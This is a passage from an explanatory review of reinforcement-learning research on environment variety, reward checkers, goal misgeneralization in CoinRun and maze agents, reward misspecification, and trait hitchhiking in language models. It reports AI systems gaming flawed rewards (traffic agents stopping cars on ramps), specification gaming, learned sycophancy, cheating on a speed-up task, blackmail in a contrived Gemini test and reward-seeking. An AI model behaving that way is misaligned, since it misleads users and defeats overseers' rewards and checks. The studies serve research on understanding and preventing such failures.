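Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested whether variety helps when the number of problems is fixed. They trained Qwen3-8B Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 generated problems. In one condition, all 20,000 came from the induction environment. In the other, 5,000 came from each of four environments:

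| Environment | The model receives | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A description and some example inputs and outputs | Its program gives the right output in every test, including hidden ones |
| Abduction | A program and an output | It finds an input that produces that output |
| Deduction | A program and an input | It predicts the output exactly |
| Fuzzing | A program and a test of it | It finds a valid input that makes the test fail |

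The main test was LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems that are closer to the induction environment than to the other three. The model trained on four environments solved slightly fewer of these problems on the first attempt but more within ten attempts. It also did significantly better on two sets of mathematics problems, Math500 and AIME 2024, although neither condition included mathematics training. Sancaktar and colleagues plot these scores over the course of training but do not tabulate them.

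The model trained only on induction had four times as many program-writing problems, so its lead on first attempts is unsurprising. Unlike the other model, it also overfitted to easy problems and got worse at those of medium difficulty. More problems of the same kind helped little, and performance still leveled off early when Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 generated problems to the original 25,000 gave better results on most programming measures than using the 81,000 real ones.

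All four checkers are pass-or-fail, but they reward different things. For instance, the abduction checker accepts any input that works, while the deduction checker accepts only one answer. The experiment therefore shows that a varied set of tasks and checkers can be better than a uniform one, but not how much of the benefit came from the tasks.

### From one environment to hundreds

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training setup. Each larger collection included all the smaller ones. When tested on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments, every model did better after training on a larger collection. The amount of data can't explain this, because even one environment can generate an unlimited number of problems.

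The environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model. Each began with its easiest problems and added a harder level whenever the model solved 90 percent of the problems at the current hardest level. After 400 training steps, the hardest level in use ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. When Zeng and colleagues instead drew problems evenly from levels 0 to 20 in all 256 environments, every model did worse. No fixed range of difficulty therefore suited every environment.

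Zeng and colleagues used all 400 of their environments to continue training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a set of 136,000 problems. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Another 3,600 hours on the old problems had raised it by only 0.49 points. In a stricter comparison, they trained a different model on either the 400 environments or 103,000 mathematics problems, with identical settings. The model scored about 2 points higher when trained on the environments. Both comparisons changed the tasks, the checkers and the difficulty schedule together, so the gains cannot be attributed to the number of environments alone.

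People wrote all 400 environments because the language models that Zeng and colleagues tried in 2025 often wrote ambiguous questions or unreliable checkers. SPADE and *Agent World Model* have since shown that models can write useful training environments. Wang and colleagues had only enough computing power to train on 526 of their 1,000 environments. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.83 to 65.94 on BFCLv3, a benchmark of calling software functions correctly. Training a smaller model on only 10 environments made its performance much worse.

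Even so, training on a larger collection of environments does not always give better results. A model trained on the 191 environments in EnvScaler scored 39.39 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, compared with 33.45 for one trained on the larger *Agent World Model* collection. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks used to develop EnvScaler overlap with τ²-bench. On BFCLv3, the model trained with EnvScaler scored 36.83, far below its score before training.

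### Measuring which variety is useful

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that adding environments can make a model worse. They collected 200 environments that require interpreting images, including puzzles, board games and mazes, and set 30 aside for testing. They argue that environments' descriptions and code are poor measures of variety because neither necessarily reflects what the model has to learn. For example, a maze and a warehouse may look different, but both require finding a target and planning a route to it.

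To measure these demands, Zhu and colleagues collected 40 attempts in each environment, half from a small model and half from a stronger one. GPT-5 broke each attempt down into abilities, such as identifying the position of a target, and merged descriptions that differed only in wording. The resulting profile of each environment recorded which abilities it required, how often, and in what order. The 200 environments required 72 core abilities in total.

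A program then built up a training set by repeatedly adding the environment with the highest value of

new abilities covered − redundancy − conflict.

Redundancy is how similar the candidate's profile is to the closest profile already in the set. Conflict measures whether training on the candidate would push the network's weights in the opposite direction from training on an environment already chosen. The program stopped after 30 environments, when it had covered all the core abilities.

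Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this set and on several others, always with 7,680 samples. The table shows its scores in the 30 test environments, some of which require a single answer and others a series of moves.

| Training environments | Single answer | Series of moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 drawn evenly from human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
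| 30 with varied descriptions | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| 30 with varied code | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| 30 chosen by ability profiles and conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Hidden similarity and conflicts between environments both lowered the scores. Without the redundancy term, the program chose 41 environments, and the scores fell to 18.6 and 11.0. Without the conflict term, it chose 34, and they fell to 18.5 and 6.8. Avoiding conflicts therefore mattered more than avoiding redundancy for tasks with a series of moves.

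The fixed budget also put the full set at a disadvantage, since it allowed about 45 samples per environment instead of 256. When Zhu and colleagues gave all 170 environments 256 samples each, which meant 5.7 times as much training, the model scored 20.5 and 9.8. It had nearly caught up on single answers but was still behind on series of moves. In another experiment with 256 samples per environment, success in the test environments peaked at 60 training environments and was about a third lower at 160.

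This seems to contradict *RLVE*, where larger collections helped every model, but those environments used only text. Zhu and colleagues compared text and image versions of the same six tasks. With text, a model trained on all six averaged 69.5 percent, close to the 70.4 percent averaged by separate models trained on one task each. With images, it averaged 43.2 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for the separate models. Conflicts between tasks may therefore be more harmful when the model also has to learn to interpret images.

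### Richer observations with the same reward

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, changed an environment without changing its reward. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the others. These were an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a household (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). Training in one usually lowered success in the others. Training in Sokoban did relatively little harm even though it is an abstract grid, while training in the more realistic ALFWorld did the most.

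The environments that preserved other skills best tended to have long observations and require long plans. Four environments are too few to establish a cause, so Liu and colleagues lengthened the observations in half of the training episodes with irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall. The goals, available actions and rewards stayed the same. The model succeeded in 24.8 percent of WebShop tasks after training on Sokoban with the added details, and in 15.0 percent after training without them. Its success rate before training was 34.4 percent, so the details reduced the loss but did not prevent it. But models trained in WebShop or ALFWorld did slightly worse on Sokoban when their training included the extra text.

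### Different checkers for the same tasks

Wang and colleagues instead kept the environments fixed and changed the checker. They compared three checkers: a language model that judged success from a record of the attempt, code that inspected the database and the final answer, and the language model given both the record and the code's results. The table shows scores on BFCLv3.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Language model only | Code only | Both |
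|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.92 | 51.92 | 55.66 | 64.50 |
| 8 billion | 53.83 | 55.46 | 60.00 | 65.94 |
| 14 billion | 61.25 | 65.44 | 65.04 | 70.18 |

The choice of checker made a difference of 12.6 points for the smallest model, more than the 9.6 points it gained from training with the best one. Training with the language-model judge alone left the smallest model worse than before. For the largest model, the choice of checker made a difference of only 5.1 points. Partial credit may explain some of the difference between checkers, because the combined checker gave 0.1 for partly completed tasks and the code-only checker gave nothing.

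The best checker for computing rewards also depends on the environment. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the code-only checker to faults in the generated software, which can make a successful attempt look like a failure. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 of 100 sampled environments. The code-only checker might do much better in software without such faults.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to change the environment without changing the checker. They kept the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 make up the tools' responses instead of running the generated software. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.52, compared with 64.50 with the real software, and they attribute the drop partly to real databases being more consistent. But made-up responses leave no database to inspect, so the checker probably changed as well. With the real software and only a language-model judge,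 the same model scored 51.92, so losing the better checker could account for the whole drop.

The amount of history given to the model also affected its score. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.50 when it was trained and tested with only the last three turns of each attempt, and 55.35 when it was trained and tested with the full history. This difference of about 9 points came from a setting that is separate from both environment variety and reward design.

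In these results, the checker had at least as large an effect as environment variety had in the other studies. But the studies used different models and benchmarks, so their point gains are not directly comparable, and none of them tested several collections of environments with several checkers. Reward changes can also have smaller effects. For the search agents that earned credit for finding evidence, the best intermediate reward raised the average score by about 3 points.

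How accurate the reward needs to be also depends on the model. Some researchers have reported that language models improve even with inaccurate rewards, or with a single training example. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such claims on several models and kinds of task. Many of the surprising results occurred only when the model was already well suited to the task. On harder tasks, these methods taught the model little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked.

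### What the starting model contributes

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to predict a large body of text (pretraining), and developers have usually trained it to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). Both stages can affect its final behavior, whatever the environments and rewards. A simulated walker, by contrast, usually starts reinforcement learning with a random network.

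In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama almost never succeeded in the science laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning there. They then fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from the laboratory, mixed with its own attempts in the shop and the household. After fine-tuning, it succeeded in 18.0 percent of laboratory tasks, and reinforcement learning with the same environment and reward as before raised this to 38.2 percent.

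Fine-tuning also changed which skills the model lost during later training. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent without fine-tuning, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent with it. Changing the starting model thus changed the final result by 19 points, about twice the effect of adding irrelevant details to the observations. The fine-tuning data included examples from WebShop but none from Sokoban. After training in WebShop, success at Sokoban rose from 12.5 to 12.8 percent without fine-tuning but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent with it.

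The starting model can also decide between behaviors that earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a task by method A in 9 percent of attempts and by method B in 1 percent, and otherwise fails. Either method earns 1, and failure earns 0. In a simple model of training, the network gives each option a score, and a higher score makes the option more likely. Each score changes at a rate of

(how often the model uses the option) × (the option's reward − the average reward).

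At first, the score for A rises nine times as fast as the score for B. By the time the model succeeds in 99 percent of attempts, it uses A in 98.6 percent and B in 0.4 percent, although the reward never favored A. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". It adds that rewards generally don't depend on the model's reasoning, so the reasoning behind a rewarded action may also depend on the starting model.

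In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported evidence of this kind from large commercial models. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and compared them with the released models. The tests measured choices in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, and how often the models cheated when asked to speed up a program. The researchers also compared responses to 50,000 real user prompts. Across the tests, the models' results were very similar with and without the later training.

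Google DeepMind concluded that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and warned that other model families may differ. A reader pointed out that the comparison does not separate those two stages because it did not include a model with pretraining alone. Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. If so, the result reflects that training more than what reinforcement learning can do. The tests may also have missed traits that reinforcement learning does spread, such as reward-seeking, or choosing actions because of what the model believes its grader will reward.

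Developers can also use fine-tuning to add traits deliberately. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its supposed values and then on invented conversations in which it showed them. The conversations were effective, and the traits carried over to situations unlike those in training. Removing a trait is harder, and Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting the examples that show an unwanted behavior often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examined include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

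## Testing predictions of learned behavior in simulated agents

Most of the explanations so far came after training. Once agents have learned to trade fruit or surf on a box, it is fairly easy to find the features of their world that made this possible, but it is much harder to predict what they will learn. A testable prediction has to name a behavior, the situations in which it will appear, and the share of training runs with different random seeds that will produce it. For example, "the walker will learn to jump" is too vague to test, so a better prediction would be that walkers from at least eight in ten runs will clear a half-meter gap that never occurred in training.

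Predictions can concern the return an agent will reach, the skills it will have, or the goals it will use those skills for when it has a choice. Goals are the hardest to predict from training results, because agents with different goals can take the same actions in every training situation and so earn the same return.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a generated level and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

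In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with a coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that had coincided with the intended one during training. It differs from a failure of skill, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

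The agents were correctly rewarded with 10 for touching the coin, but every coin in training lay at the end of its level, so a reward of 10 for reaching the end would have produced the same number at every step. The training data therefore favored neither goal. Rewriting the reward formula would not have helped, but changing the levels did. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and placing it at random more often helped further. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The reward stayed the same in both experiments, so they are direct evidence that the variety of the environment affects which goal an agent learns.

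This effect depends on the kind of variety. The original training levels differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agents to cope with new levels. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agents did not learn to pursue the coin itself.

In another replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the trained agent's score could be mistaken for partial success, because a character crossing a level often hits the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

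Watching the agent doesn't fully settle its goal either, since it might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues investigated this by letting agents pass through the wall. The learning algorithm trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference to them. But the agent continued through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Apparently the critic had learned to value reaching the wall instead of the coin, while the actor had learned to move right.

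Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. A simulated mouse trained with cheese in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, it was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Other researchers had proposed both experiments beforehand to demonstrate this kind of failure. People can therefore sometimes predict which goals an agent will mix up, at least when the environment was designed to cause the mistake.

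### How often training must separate two goals

The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can cost the agent reward. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return, it may stop at this one whenever

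α ≤ ε.

For example, if 2 percent of levels distinguish the two goals and training allows an error of 5 percent, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still stay within the allowed error. The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible under this condition, but whether it happens depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, in three maze tasks. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents in two of the tasks (cheese in the corner, and keys and chests) learned the right goal only once α reached about 10 percent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent could mistake the dish for its goal, about 1 percent was enough. This tenfold difference between similar tasks suggests that designers can't yet calculate the threshold and have to measure it.

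A designer can also choose levels by regret, as Bauer and colleagues did for AdA. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels come up more often in training. In theory, this solves the problem if the agent can see the whole level, because some policy then has zero regret on every level, and any policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε loses at most ε in expected return under every distribution of levels.

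When 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, agents trained with regret-based selection learned to find the cheese, while those trained with random sampling did not. The best version calculated the true maximum return of each level and worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but that maximum can seldom be calculated for real tasks. In keys and chests, the same method with estimated regret did worse than random sampling, probably because agents rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so the regret estimates were too low. The guarantee also holds only if the reward is correct on rare levels and the generator can produce them.

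### Forecasts about a maze-solving mouse

In 2023 a team led by Alex Turner studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had been trained with cheese placed anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. Before publishing the results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described the training in an online post, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He asked readers to predict what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere, which features of a maze would matter, and what the team would find inside the network. Because the network already existed, the answers were forecasts of its behavior in new situations and could not test whether people can predict how results vary across seeds.

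Several readers expected, roughly correctly, that the mouse would head for the top right corner and turn aside for cheese that was close enough. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the rest it usually went toward the corner, though in some mazes it reached neither.

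One reader estimated the probability that each of several distances would matter after controlling for the others. Peli Grietzer, a team member, later analyzed these effects in more detail.

| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when … | Reader's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the cheese is closer to the corner, in a straight line | 90% | Strong support |
| the cheese is closer to the corner, in steps | 92% | No support; the effect reversed |
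| the cheese is closer to the fork, in steps | 73% | Strong support |
| the cheese is closer to the fork, in a straight line | 70% | Weak support |
| the fork is closer to the corner, in a straight line | 35% | No support |

The reader was most confident about the effect that reversed. Distances within a maze are strongly correlated, and Grietzer treated the reversal as a statistical artifact rather than a real preference for distant cheese. The weakly supported effect disappeared in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also ran the analysis on networks trained with the cheese in corner regions of other sizes, from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. Both strongly supported effects had the same direction in every network, while the weakly supported one was zero in three networks and reversed in another.

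The first row of the table is the hardest to explain by the reward. If a mouse were maximizing discounted reward, its behavior would depend on how many steps away the cheese was, but not on the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner. The effect of that distance reflects where the cheese had been in training. Even the network trained with cheese across a 15-by-15 region showed this effect, although wider regions improved performance overall. The networks trained with the two smallest regions, 1 by 1 and 2 by 2, did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 corner.

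Using three distances, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted whether a trained simulated mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. Even this task was easier than predicting the mouse's behavior from its training setup, because they had thousands of observations of the trained mouse.

Forecasts about the network's inner workings were harder to score. Five readers gave probabilities of 60 to 85 percent that the team would conclude the policy combined a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part. The team did conclude that the network pursued several goals depending on the maze. Another reader answered only "conclude what you want", a reasonable objection because the question asked about the researchers' interpretation. Readers' probabilities that the network planned toward a single goal ranged from 0.5 to 80 percent.

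Readers were also asked whether the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places by changing no more than 0.01 percent of the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an image). They gave probabilities of 1 to 40 percent that this would work in at least three-quarters of mazes. Mini and colleagues often steered the mouse by changing a single activation out of 32,768 in one layer, or 0.003 percent. But they could not send it everywhere, and steering worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual path to the corner.

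### Calculating preferences from a training history

The readers relied on intuition and knowledge of similar networks. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used a formula instead. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, and some mazes contained a distracting object that earned no reward. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

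Agents trained with a single rewarded object chose fairly consistently between two unfamiliar ones, even though their training gave them little basis for the choice. Brown and Young used each agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on a second goal still favored features of the first. Shape usually mattered more than color, and crosses had the strongest influence.

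The formula gives each object a value. Training raises the value of the goal, and the values of other objects change in proportion to their similarity to it:

change for another object = (its similarity to the goal ÷ the goal's similarity to itself) × change for the goal.

The probability of reaching an object is then proportional to e raised to its value, and reaching neither object has a value of zero. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, full training on a red cross raises its value from −1.38 to 1.43. A blue cross gets 63 percent of this increase and a red plus sign gets 29 percent, so their values become 0.57 and −1.02. In a maze with both, the formula predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross about 57 percent of the time, the red plus about 12 percent, and neither the rest of the time. The calculation for a second goal starts from the values left by the first.

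Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, consisting of the similarities and a few other settings, to the behavior of some agents and then predicted the behavior of others. The formula did better than every alternative they tried, including one that considered only the last goal. It also worked when fitted only to agents with one goal and tested on agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order mattered less than which goals had appeared.

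This comes closer than any other work described here to predicting a learned goal from the training setup. But it needs data from many agents trained in the same kind of maze, and it covers one algorithm and one network design. Each agent had a single seed, so the experiment can't show how often a given training history leads to the predicted preference. The importance of shape may also not carry over to other settings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape there.

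### Abrupt changes under a misspecified reward

In these mazes, agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead studied agents that learned to maximize an incorrect reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for the video game Riverraid and for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored the networks by the reward the researchers considered correct.

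With five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the correct one. In four of these cases the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the aim was to shorten commutes, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway. Networks above a certain size stopped those cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. In an invented example, 20 cars that all merge and travel at 20 meters per second have an average speed of 20. If two wait forever and the other 18 speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, although two commuters never arrive.

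A designer who tested only small networks would have seen the intended behavior. Comparing the flawed reward with the correct one would not have given a clear warning either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks, even for trained agents. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task also lowered the correct reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised the correct reward and then lowered it.

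Some flawed rewards did no harm. In another version of Riverraid, agents earned reward for surviving without shooting, while the correct reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start. The choice of correct reward can also be debatable, as in the insulin task. Larger networks reduced patients' health risks but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure because they had defined the correct reward by cost.

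Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect harmful policies without knowing the correct reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a smaller network. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent. A detector based on the average difference in actions scored 88.9 percent on a traffic bottleneck but only 45.2 percent on the pandemic task. Another, based on how much the difference varied within an episode, scored 88.1 percent on the pandemic task but 57.1 percent on one of the merging tasks. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough. Such detectors need a trained policy to examine, so they might catch harmful behavior before anyone uses the agent but can't predict it before training.

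### What lists of surprises can show

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed rewards, so their five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail in practice. Collections of specification gaming examples, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designer did not intend, are even less suited to that purpose. Pan and colleagues mention several earlier cases, including agents that circled in Atari games to collect small repeated rewards, an agent that kept the ball in play in Pong instead of winning the point, and hide-and-seek agents that fled the play area.

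Lists of surprising agent behavior help designers check a new reward for the same loopholes. But they don't show how often surprises occur, because researchers are far more likely to write up an agent that does something strange than one that does what they expected. A list of 50 surprises could come from 100 training runs or from 100,000. The lists also include only cases that someone noticed, so they may leave out agents that pursued the wrong goal but were never tested in situations that would have revealed it.

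To measure the rate, researchers would have to record predictions for a series of training runs and publish every outcome. Turner's team did part of this for one network by recording its predictions during the project and promising in advance to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

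## Measuring which traits training spreads in language models

A trait is a measurable property of a language model's behavior, such as agreeing with mistaken users. Researchers can choose a trait in advance and track how often it appears in thousands of answers as training goes on. Some traits become more common even though the reward does not explicitly include them. Researchers have recently tried to explain why, and to predict which traits will spread.

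### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes how a training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation came before the rewarded action. A robot rewarded for picking up trash might learn to grab when its network's trash detector is active near the center of view. This rule, which Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) repeats from Turner, doesn't refer to reward. Turner concluded that training on a reward doesn't by itself produce an agent that wants reward. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin fits this account.

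An agent could still learn to pursue reward if thinking about reward was part of the computation that training strengthened. The behavioral selection model, developed at Redwood Research, is a way of reasoning about when this would happen. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does, sometimes only in particular contexts. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that causes training to reinforce it. Patterns that were likely before training also have an advantage. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, focuses on this advantage by considering the properties a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins.

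### The Price equation

A pattern can also spread because it occurs alongside whatever earns the reward. Animal breeders have long known this effect. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use this example, call the corresponding effect in language models trait hitchhiking, and show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes it exactly.

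Let P(y) be the probability of an output y, counted together with its prompt. Let s(y) be the output's trait score, for instance 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level is the average score:

T = Σ P(y) s(y).

A training step changes each probability from P(y) to P′(y). Call the ratio ω(y) = P′(y)/P(y), so that an output with ω = 1.2 has become 20 percent more likely. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω, weighted by P, is 1. The new trait level is

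T′ = Σ P′(y) s(y) = Σ P(y) ω(y) s(y),

which is the old average of ω × s. The change is therefore

T′ − T = average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s),

where multiplying by average(ω) is harmless because it equals 1. In words, a trait's average changes by its covariance with reinforcement. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequencies.

The full equation has a second term, the average of ω × (change in s), which covers traits whose score can change while the output stays the same. A flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so this term is zero for traits of the text. It can matter for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because training may change how the network represents them.

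In an invented example with four possible outputs, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the trait is praising the user's question.

| Output | Reward | Praise | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with praise | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct, without praise | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, with praise | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
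| Wrong, without praise | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Praise rises from 60 to 64 percent because 80 percent of the correct answers contain praise, compared with 40 percent of the wrong ones. The covariance is 0.64 − 1 × 0.60 = 0.04. If later steps continue in the same way, the wrong answers disappear and praise levels off at 80 percent, since all the remaining answers earn the same reward. This reward was written correctly, so hitchhiking differs from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward.

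The equation holds both for traits that earn reward and for traits that only accompany it, so telling them apart takes an experiment. Soubki and colleagues describe one from 1982, in which Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more, so long tails themselves attracted mates and were not merely a side effect of good health. The equivalent test for a language model is to add praise to an answer, or remove it, and check whether the reward changes.

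### Tests with hints and internal features

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a model small enough for them to calculate everything, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward was the same in every version of the test and depended only on an answer's hidden quality, not on the trait. The trait still rose in versions where it was more common among good answers, and fell where it was more common among bad ones.

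Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In five conditions, each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, such as "D". The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They ran each condition with three seeds, for 100 updates per run.

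Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. They asked each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time. When training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. In the other three conditions, the suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The change they calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

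The reward was the same in all six conditions, so the difference must come from the prompts, which are part of the environment. One could have predicted the pattern from the incentives. With four options, a guess is right 25 percent of the time, so following the suggestion beats guessing only if suggestions are right more often than that. The threshold would be higher for a model that could already do the arithmetic. In the 50 percent condition, following the suggestion earned no reward on half the training questions, and the model still learned to follow it. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels made a clear difference. It probably takes many more counterexamples to discourage the shortcut here because copying a letter is so much easier for a small model than multiplying.

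The third experiment followed traits inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it trained on school-level word problems. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into thousands of separate features, and picked 15 of them. Before training, five were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong answers, and five were unrelated to correctness. They read the features from layer 12 and let training change only the later layers, so that a given text would always activate the same features. Over 20 updates, the correlation between the calculated and measured changes was 0.98.

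Close agreement is unsurprising, because the equation is an algebraic identity. The experiments mainly confirm that a modest sample of outputs is enough to estimate the covariance. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, and anyone with that model could measure the trait directly. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them. Forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions about how the covariance changes.

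The one real prediction in the third experiment came from measuring, before training, how each feature correlated with correctness. This correlation generally indicated whether the feature would rise or fall, but not by how much. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, while the model kept improving at the problems. The equation implies that by then the features no longer covaried with whatever training was still reinforcing.

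When developers find an unwanted trait that has spread alongside rewarded ones, they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. The penalty helps only with traits that someone has thought to measure.

### Forecasting which traits will change

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as quantities that researchers can measure and compare, and Apollo Research tested it on several training pipelines. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favor strategies that work in many environments, including thinking about what earns reward.

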